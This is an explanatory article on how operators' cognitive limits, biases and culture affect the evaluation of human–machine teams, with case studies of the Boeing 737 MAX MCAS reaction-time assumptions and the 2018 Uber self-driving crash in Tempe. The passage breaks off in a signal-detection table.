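# Operators' cognitive limits, biases and culture in the evaluation of human–machine teams

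## Why the operator belongs in the test

Test and evaluation is the planned series of trials and analyses that a developer, buyer or regulator uses to judge whether a system is fit for use. Most automated systems work with an operator, who supervises the machine, directs it, takes over from it in an emergency or makes the final decision with its advice. Operator and machine form a human–machine team, and passengers, patients or soldiers are affected by team performance, the result that the two produce together. Measurements of the machine alone, such as how often it identifies an aircraft correctly, how early it detects a pedestrian or how many tumours it finds, are the natural ones to take, but they leave out the operator's part in that result.

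A decision aid recommends an answer that a person may accept or reject. Suppose one labels radar contacts as friendly or hostile and gets 90 out of 100 right, and the buyer adds an operator to catch the other ten. If the operator catches three of those errors but also overturns five correct labels because the contacts looked odd, the team gets 88 right, two fewer than the machine alone. If the operator catches eight and overturns five, the team gets 93 right. The buyer cannot tell from the machine's 90% score which of these teams he has bought. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a briefing for the US defence test community, states more generally that an evaluator cannot predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members.

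How many errors operators catch and how many good answers they reject depends at least on their cognitive limits, biases and culture. Cognitive limits are bounds on attention, memory, speed and endurance that apply to operators in general, however willing or well trained. Bias is a lasting tendency to favour or distrust machine advice, and it can persist even when the operator has plenty of time to check. National groups may also differ in how readily they defer to a machine, so a result from one country's crews may not apply to another's.

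It is useful to distinguish cognitive limits, biases and culture because they require different remedies. An operator who misses seven errors in ten because of time pressure needs fewer contacts or another colleague. An operator who misses as many because the aid has nearly always been right needs a better sense of when it fails, and extra time may help little. If the seven-in-ten figure comes from a single national group, evaluators should test operators from another country before the system is sold there. Evaluators do not give all three factors equal attention. The summary lists of human measures that Wojton and colleagues compiled include working memory, attention, workload, fatigue, trust and reliance, but have no entry for culture.

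### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of an operator's mental capacity that a task takes up. Testers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from operators' reports, behaviour and physiological responses. These measures do not always agree. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) examine this problem in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*

The best-known measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland started from ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental and manual tasks to aircraft simulation. The questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. Originally each person also weighted the scales by importance, but many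 researchers now skip that step and sum or average the raw ratings.

*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews studies that used a computer exercise in which people juggle several cockpit-like tasks. Across 19 articles, the mean score was 25.3 for the low-load version and 62.8 for the high-load version. But the low-load means ranged from 10 to 56 and the high-load means from 45 to 77, so a score of 50 could come from either version. The index works well for comparing two designs within one trial but poorly as an absolute limit. Its most obvious weakness is that, as *Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out, people fill it in after the task. An operator who was overwhelmed for forty seconds of a quiet hour has to summarize the whole hour in six ratings from memory.

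To estimate the load of a main task, a tester can give the operator a small secondary task, such as pressing a button at each tone, and see how badly the operator does it. But the two tasks compete for the operator's capacity. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* gives the example of driving, which often gets worse when the driver has a second task such as a phone call. In a safety trial, the tester may then record failures that the measurement itself caused.

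Physiological signals (brain activity, heart activity, eye movements) avoid this because sensors can record them continuously while the operator works, but they are harder to interpret. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, caution that science does not yet fully explain how bodily processes relate to mental states. They add that the equipment is often expensive and that the measures take expertise to develop.

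Workload is how busy the operator's mind is, while situation awareness is how well the operator perceives what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next. These three parts come from a model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. For example, an air traffic controller perceives the positions of two aircraft, understands where each is headed, and projects whether their paths will cross. A controller can fail at any of the three, so one who has every position right may still miss the conflict. Under this definition, the operator needs to know only what the task requires.

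Endsley also devised the standard test, a freeze probe called SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique). The tester stops a simulation at a random moment, removes the information from the displays and asks questions about the situation, such as which aircraft are in the sector, which of them are climbing and which two will come too close. The score is the share of correct answers. According to the review *Measuring Situation Awareness*, SAGAT detected the difference that researchers expected between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as designed. These figures are rough, because some of the expected differences may not have existed. SAGAT cannot be used in most live trials because they cannot be paused. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded brain signals alongside SAGAT in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, looking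 for a measure that needs no pause.

Operational testers mostly use post-mission questionnaires, which are much easier to administer. Green and colleagues consider them inadequate, partly because critics say that SART, a popular one, largely measures workload. They also warn against inferring awareness from success. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee it, and an operator can succeed in an easy trial with very little awareness. They also describe one of Endsley's experiments, in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. Automation can therefore weaken the awareness that operators need when the machine fails, and testers will not see this effect in a trial where the machine never fails.

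### Following advice and rejecting it

Once an aid has given its advice, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: a good answer lost |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error gets through | Correct decision: the error caught |

Automation bias, in the lower left cell, is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Omissions fit the table if we count the aid's silence as advice that all is well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both forms in aviation and monitoring tasks with older automation, and cites evidence of automation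 bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Algorithm aversion, in the upper right cell, is the opposite fault of rejecting an automated system's advice when the evidence favours relying on it.

Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is likely to be right and checking or overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. Many researchers instead use the term "appropriate reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. This definition depends on whether the advice was actually correct, not on whether it was likely to be. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that the four-cell table grades people by an outcome they could not have known. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, an operator who follows it in the one case where it is wrong is counted as over-relying, even though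 the decision was sensible. The paper proposes grading the operator's strategy instead, which should be to defer when the aid can be expected to do better than the operator would alone. A single case of over-reliance therefore does not prove bias. To show bias, a tester needs many decisions and a measure of how well the operator performs without the aid.

An operator who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have been misled by it or may have made the same mistake independently, and the final decision alone doesn't show which. To separate the two, researchers ask for a first answer before showing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a standard measure of automation bias based on this procedure, the rate at which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) pairs it with the reverse case, in which a person corrects a wrong first answer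 after right advice. Asking for a first answer gives clearer evidence of influence, but it is also a known way to reduce over-reliance, so it may shrink the effect being measured.

### Team accuracy in a two-option task

For a task with only two possible answers, the table turns into a short formula. Let p be the aid's accuracy, A the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and R the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. The team can be correct by two routes. Either the aid is right and the operator accepts, which happens in a share pA of all cases, or the aid is wrong and the operator rejects, in a share (1 − p)R. Rejecting the advice means choosing the other answer, and with two options the other answer to a wrong one is right. Hence

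Team accuracy = pA + (1 − p)R

Return to the radar aid with p = 0.90, and let the operator accept 95% of its right advice. The first term is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. With R = 0.30 the second term adds 0.03, and the team reaches 0.885, worse than the machine alone. With R = 0.60 it adds 0.06 and the team reaches 0.915. The person adds value only if the errors caught, (1 − p)R, outnumber the good answers lost, p(1 − A), that is, if

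R > p(1 − A) / (1 − p)

which comes to 0.045 / 0.10 = 0.45. An operator who overturns just one right answer in twenty must therefore catch nearly half of the aid's errors merely to break even.

The condition becomes harder to meet as machines improve. If p rises to 0.99 and A stays at 0.95, the required R is 4.95, which is impossible because nobody can catch more than 100% of the errors. At that accuracy, even an operator who catches every error has to accept about 99% of the right advice before supervision improves on the machine alone. Supervision can therefore lower overall accuracy, but good machines may still need an operator, because the formula counts every error equally and some errors matter more than others.

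The overall rate at which people follow the aid cannot replace A and R. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right in 66.7% of cases and an operator who follows it in 66.7%. The team is always right if the operator rejects only wrong advice, but right just a third of the time if the operator rejects only right advice.

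*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives measured values for A and R. In its experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI set to be correct 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict accepted 67.8% of its correct advice (A) and rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice (R), for a team accuracy of 61.8%. Others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. They accepted 77.4% of the correct advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, for a team accuracy of 66.9%. The richer display raised team accuracy because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. Team accuracy alone would not reveal that they also caught fewer of its errors. Both groups were less accurate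 than the AI alone. With the richer display, R would have had to exceed 0.68 for the team to do better than the AI.

Teams of people and AI usually perform worse than the better of the two would alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments on people working with generative AI from 420 papers. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two. This second figure rests on a small and perhaps untypical part of the evidence, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only light human checks. But an earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), also found a shortfall, of 0.23, in a largely separate set of studies, with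 losses where the AI was stronger and gains where the person was.

Human–machine teams can outperform both their human members and their best AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a question-answering contest in which teams got 81.7% right, compared with little more than a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. The people could choose between two AI answers, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both. Choosing between two answers may be easier than finding the errors in a single AI's work.

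A and R also reflect people's own skill, not only their reliance on the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined ten datasets, among them skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and resisted it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Assuming that people who already agreed with the AI kept their answer, the published shares imply roughly A = 0.82 and R = 0.45 over all cases. An evaluator who put the disagreement rates, 0.34 and 0.80, into the formula would badly misjudge the team.

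The formula leaves out time. An operator who rejects a wrong label in two seconds scores the same as one who takes two minutes, though the aircraft may be gone by then. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) partly addresses this by counting both the harm from wrong decisions and the burden of reconciling conflicting advice.

It also treats all errors as equally bad. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) penalizes a mistake more than it rewards a correct decision, which matters when the operator can choose between accepting the advice and solving the task. But a uniform penalty leaves the threshold at 0.45, because it applies equally to accepting a wrong recommendation and overturning a right one. If the first does three times as much harm as the second, the required R falls by two-thirds, to 0.15, and the operator with R = 0.30 is worth having despite lowering the team's accuracy.

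Finally, A and R change as operators gain experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate machine can therefore lower its operator's R. Testers like to plant extra errors to collect data faster, but these may make operators more watchful than they would be with the finished system. Early encounters with a system also strongly shape later behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a trial on an operator's first day may not predict how they will behave in the sixth month.

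### Three ways to include the operator

The easiest way to include the operator is to assume a fixed level of performance. The evaluator assumes, for example, that the operator reacts within a set time or catches 60% of errors, and calculates the rest. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and it may be enough for a first comparison of designs. But because the number is an input, the analysis cannot show that it is wrong, and the same value is used for tired and rested operators.

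An operator model makes the operator's behaviour depend on conditions. A fixed reaction time counts as one in the loosest sense, but a more useful model lets reactions slow as workload rises, or lets R fall after a long run of correct advice. Some models are full computer simulations, and *Synthetic TLX* explores using simulated agents to forecast workload scores before anyone attempts the task. A model can run through thousands of situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage, but its forecasts still need checking against people, in conditions close to those where the evaluator means to use it.

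Of the three methods, only a trial with real people can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to assume. But a trial is slow, and it yields few of the cases the evaluator needs, those in which the aid is wrong. With an aid that is 90% accurate, 100 decisions include about ten wrong recommendations, so the difference between R = 0.30 and R = 0.60, which decides whether the radar operator helps or harms, is about three more errors caught. Trials are also difficult to compare, because there is no agreed set of measures for such teams, as Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) found in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*. And a trial measures only its participants, who are often volunteers or a single crew from one country, on their best behaviour because they know that someone is watching.

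## Pilot reaction times in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each flight, a faulty sensor reading triggered an automatic function that pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. Boeing had foreseen that this function might activate by mistake, but rated the danger as moderate because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. The designers relied partly on this fixed assumption when deciding how much protection to build in.

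### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, this tail surface to avoid constantly pushing or pulling on the control column.

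*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. It activated when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS resumed five seconds later if the measured angle was still too high. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric trim motor, after which the pilots had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

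One faulty sensor was enough to set MCAS off. After the accidents, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), MCAS had no voting between sensors and no other feature to limit the effects of a sensor failure. Boeing had extended MCAS from high to low speeds during flight testing, and the panel found no documented safety analysis of the later versions. Around the same time, in early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual.

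### How four seconds entered the design

Manufacturers class possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the design must guard against it. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning it might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. For that rating, Boeing assumed that the pilots would respond in time, which let it treat them as the safeguard. Without a timely response, the same failure can destroy the aircraft, and a catastrophic failure requires far stronger safeguards, including protection against any single fault.

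The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot knows in advance which malfunction is coming and could correct it at once, which would make the test too easy. The guidance therefore tells test pilots to wait, often for one second to represent recognition and three more to represent reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers had turned this instruction into a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. For MCAS, which moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, the calculation was

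0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

and Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of this size.

The review team found no studies to support the FAA's times. The three-second figure dates to at least 1968 guidance, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Reliable automation gives them less reason to do so. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use the standard figure without showing that it suited a particular failure. The team also cited FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study, qualified airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

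Boeing also assumed that pilots would immediately trim away any unusual force on the control column, and concluded that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one because the crew would restore the aircraft to its starting condition each time. This reasoning works only if the crew fully corrects each movement, since any uncorrected parts add up.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator, but its engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a sensor fault. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. The test therefore measured their responses without the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also produce.

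The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, told victims' families that these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but still incorrect.

### What the crews faced

The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor on its left side that read about 21 degrees too high. The KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) reconstructs the flight almost second by second. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for most of the flight. Nine seconds later the first officer reported that the airspeed displays disagreed, and half a minute after that he reported that the altitude displays disagreed too. He asked the controller how high the aircraft was. The captain called for the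 memory items for unreliable airspeed, the steps that pilots learn by heart, and got no response.

About two minutes after take-off, the flaps finished retracting and the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew began to trim nose-up roughly eleven seconds after the movement started, nearly three times the assumed four seconds. They then extended the flaps, which disables MCAS, and the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. He found it ten seconds before the flaps were fully retracted again and MCAS resumed.

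Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times while the captain was flying, and the crew trimmed back every time. By the KNKT's timestamps, they did so after about four seconds on average, with times ranging from one to six seconds and seven of the 21 at five seconds or longer. But the crew never identified the repeated movements as a runaway stabilizer, which called for using the cutout switches. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the airspeed checklist and answering the controllers, who kept changing the aircraft's heading. An evaluator who timed only the trim corrections might still have judged the crew adequate.

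Just over a minute before the recording ended, the captain asked the first officer to take control. The first officer also trimmed the nose back up, but for only one to four seconds at a time, so the nose-down trim he didn't reverse accumulated. In less than 50 seconds the stabilizer setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By then he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms) of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

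On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. Shortly after lift-off, the captain's stick shaker started, the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and a general caution alert came on. The first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began to counter it three seconds after it stopped, but he countered it only partly. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them, as the FAA had instructed after the Lion Air accident.

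On the Ethiopian flight, switching off the stabilizer trim motor also removed the electric trim that could have brought the nose back up. The hand wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX training syllabus did not specifically cover this. The flight data suggest that the crew switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact. After two brief nose-up inputs, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. This account of the flight comes from the NTSB's summary of preliminary findings.

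Pilots had faced a similar confusion of alerts in 2009, when an Air France Airbus crashed in the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the successive failure messages had kept the crew from quickly diagnosing the problem or connecting the messages to the right procedure. The NTSB also cites research in which competing alerts narrowed pilots' attention and delayed their responses or led them to deal with the wrong problem first. Together, alerts can therefore weaken the situation awareness that each is meant to improve. A pilot may perceive every warning without understanding that a single sensor has caused them all.

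### Would better-trained crews have coped?

After the accidents, some people argued that well-trained pilots would have saved both aircraft. The best evidence for this is the Lion Air aircraft's flight the evening before it crashed. A different crew faced the same sensor fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta.

The training record of the first officer on flight 610 also gives the argument some support. His assessors had noted weak situation awareness, difficulty with manual flying and a misunderstanding of stall recovery. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators named inadequate pilot training as a contributing factor, alongside mechanical and design problems.

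But the crew that landed safely did not behave as Boeing had assumed either. They used the cutout switches only after several activations, and they had help from an off-duty pilot in the observer's seat, who told them the aircraft was diving. The captain may have suspected the sensor because he seems to have known that mechanics had just replaced it. He turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. Afterwards he reported neither the stick shaker nor the runaway stabilizer to the mechanics. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Better training might have saved flight 610, but one successful crew does not show that four seconds was a reasonable expectation.

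Licensing rules are one reason pilots differ between countries, and they are easier to compare than the national attitudes that researchers try to measure by surveying pilots. US airlines could not hire a co-pilot with fewer than 1,500 flight hours, while some other countries required only a commercial licence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would take "immediate action" because it did not account for this difference. But flight hours do not explain the Lion Air accident. The captain had about 6,000 hours and the first officer more than 5,000, most of them on 737s, and both had passed their latest proficiency checks.

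Boeing also expected MAX pilots to have experience with the previous 737, but the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. The review team found that the Boeing test pilots and FAA evaluation pilots who tried out the aircraft before certification were not representative of the airline pilots who would fly it.

A manufacturer that sells an aircraft worldwide can ask airlines to train their crews to a stated standard, but it then has to test the design with crews who only just meet that standard. If they cannot cope, the manufacturer must raise the standard or change the aircraft. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the agency's report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. However well those pilots performed, Boeing's assumptions about pilot reactions are open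 to criticism because the company had not tested them under the conditions that a sensor fault creates.

### What an average conceals

Even reaction times measured under the right conditions can mislead if the evaluator reduces them to one number. The table shows two invented trials, each with ten crews and a four-second limit.

| Invented trial | Seconds until each crew responds correctly | Average | Crews over the limit |
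|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizer movement alone | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 3.7 | 4 of 10 |
| Same movement with stick shaker and disagreeing instruments | 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 20, never | 7.4 for the nine that respond | 7 of 10 |

In the first trial, the average reaction time is within the limit, although four crews in ten are late. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer moves 1.9 degrees before the slowest crew responds, compared with the 1.08 degrees Boeing allowed for. In the second trial, the alerts barely affect the fastest crews but badly delay the slower ones. One crew never responds and therefore has no reaction time, so the average excludes the trial's worst result. Raising the limit to ten seconds would cover every crew in the first trial but still leave out three in the second.

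Real crews also respond differently to the same warning. Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018 contain 27 cases in which a 737's stick shaker activated during or shortly after take-off. The KNKT reports that 18 crews returned to the airport, three diverted, five continued to their destination and one outcome is unknown. Clint Balog, who teaches human performance at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Daily Herald that some pilots stay focused no matter how many warnings they get. He thought better testing could help account for differences in skill and experience.

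The useful figure for a safety assessment is the share of crews who fail to respond in time, and even a small share matters. If a sensor fails in this way once in 100,000 flights and one crew in 100 then loses the aircraft, the result is one crash in ten million flights. That is roughly the limit for a failure rated hazardous, and regulators set a stricter limit for a catastrophic one. To be 95% confident that fewer than one crew in 100 would fail, an evaluator would have to test about 300 crews and see every one succeed. Few manufacturers could run such a trial for each possible failure. A design that compares the two sensors and disables MCAS when they disagree would depend much less on how quickly pilots react.

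### Recommendations and new rules

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Under the first, Boeing would have to reconsider every MAX safety assessment that relied on immediate and correct pilot action, taking into account all the alerts that might occur at the same time, and improve the design, procedures or training where pilots might act differently. The second extended this to all other US-certified airliners, and under the third the FAA would alert foreign regulators. The NTSB also wanted validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and regulations requiring manufacturers to use them. The last two recommendations concerned diagnostic tools that would show crews which action to take first.

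A month later, individual members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, who did not have to agree on their proposals, suggested more specific changes to the tests. They wanted manufacturers to justify recognition and reaction times for each failure, with all its alerts active, and test pilots to wait that long before responding. They also wanted tests to include cases in which pilots do not do what the designers expect, for example by failing to trim. They proposed that the FAA use ordinary airline captains and first officers with a range of experience when it assesses training outside a real aircraft. They also asked the FAA to re-examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on pilot action, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

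The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires a safety assessment when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing design. The assessment must consider the effects of failures on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems distinguish between warnings, cautions and advisories and help crews decide what to do first. Congress later exempted applications filed before the act, including those for two more versions of the MAX, but required Boeing to add other safety features to the MAX.

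In August 2024 the FAA updated its main safety-assessment rule for airliners. The rule now requires aircraft to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time, and designers to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. It does not specify a reaction time, so manufacturers and the FAA still have to decide what reaction time is realistic for each failure.

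## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, made the more basic assumption that the operators of its test cars would be looking at the road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the automated driving system failed, was behind the wheel with a television show streaming on her phone.

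### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
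| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Label changes to "other", an unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
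| 1.2 | Label returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; software holds back braking | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The changing labels mattered because the software used them to predict where an object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions. As a result, it tracked a woman for more than four seconds as she walked steadily across the road, but did not predict that she would reach the car's lane. The software also wasn't designed to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for a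 pedestrian.

Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency, which it defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to let her take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision, the car would then brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

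Tests at the site showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g. The limit on how fast braking could increase was even more restrictive. Reaching the permitted maximum took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber later removed the one-second delay and quadrupled the permitted rate of increase.

In the dashboard video, the pedestrian seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin an effective response.

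That estimate is cautious. Braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph, the car needs about 70 feet to stop, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at a constant 44 mph. A driver who could brake fully and instantly could therefore have waited until about 1.1 seconds before impact to brake and still have stopped in time. The operator looked up at roughly that moment, with no time left to react.

### One person as the last safeguard

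Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on operators to make up for the software's errors. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

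Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second operator, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the driver, who had to look away from the road now and then to record events on a tablet. The change let the company put more cars on the road, but it removed a colleague who might have seen a hazard or objected to the driver's phone use.

Uber trained operators for three weeks, partly on a closed course where motorised dummies represented pedestrians. Operators had to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and they could be fired for using a phone. The operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times with the system driving and had received an award for her performance.

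The inward-facing cameras could have shown whether operators followed these rules, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because most checks followed a report of possible misconduct, the true number may have been much higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. On the night of the crash she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before impact, but its data showed that she had not.

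The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

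The safety driver was streaming a television show, which was misconduct rather than the result of a cognitive limit. She had put the phone in place before the drive began, so her attention did not simply fade. But a company that relies on one person's attention has to check whether that person is attentive, and Uber already knew that other operators had broken the rule she broke.

### How attention fades on watch

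Even an operator without a phone would have had a difficult task. During the Second World War, trained British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines as their watches went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a shift. His participants watched a pointer that moved around a clock-like dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours.

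*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. In many later experiments, this vigilance decrement was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Uber's phone ban and its rule about hovering hands were mostly ways of urging operators to be attentive, and gave them no feedback while they drove.

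### Lost sensitivity or a stricter threshold

An operator who misses a hazard may be unable to distinguish it from the background, or may half-notice it and decide that it doesn't justify a response. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as hits. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, on average more for a real signal than for a harmless event, with some overlap between the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold of evidence at which the observer responds, measured from the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of signals that the observer reports, F the share of harmless events reported by mistake, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

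d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The table applies these formulas to an invented observer at the start of a watch and to three ways performance might later decline.

| Invented observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
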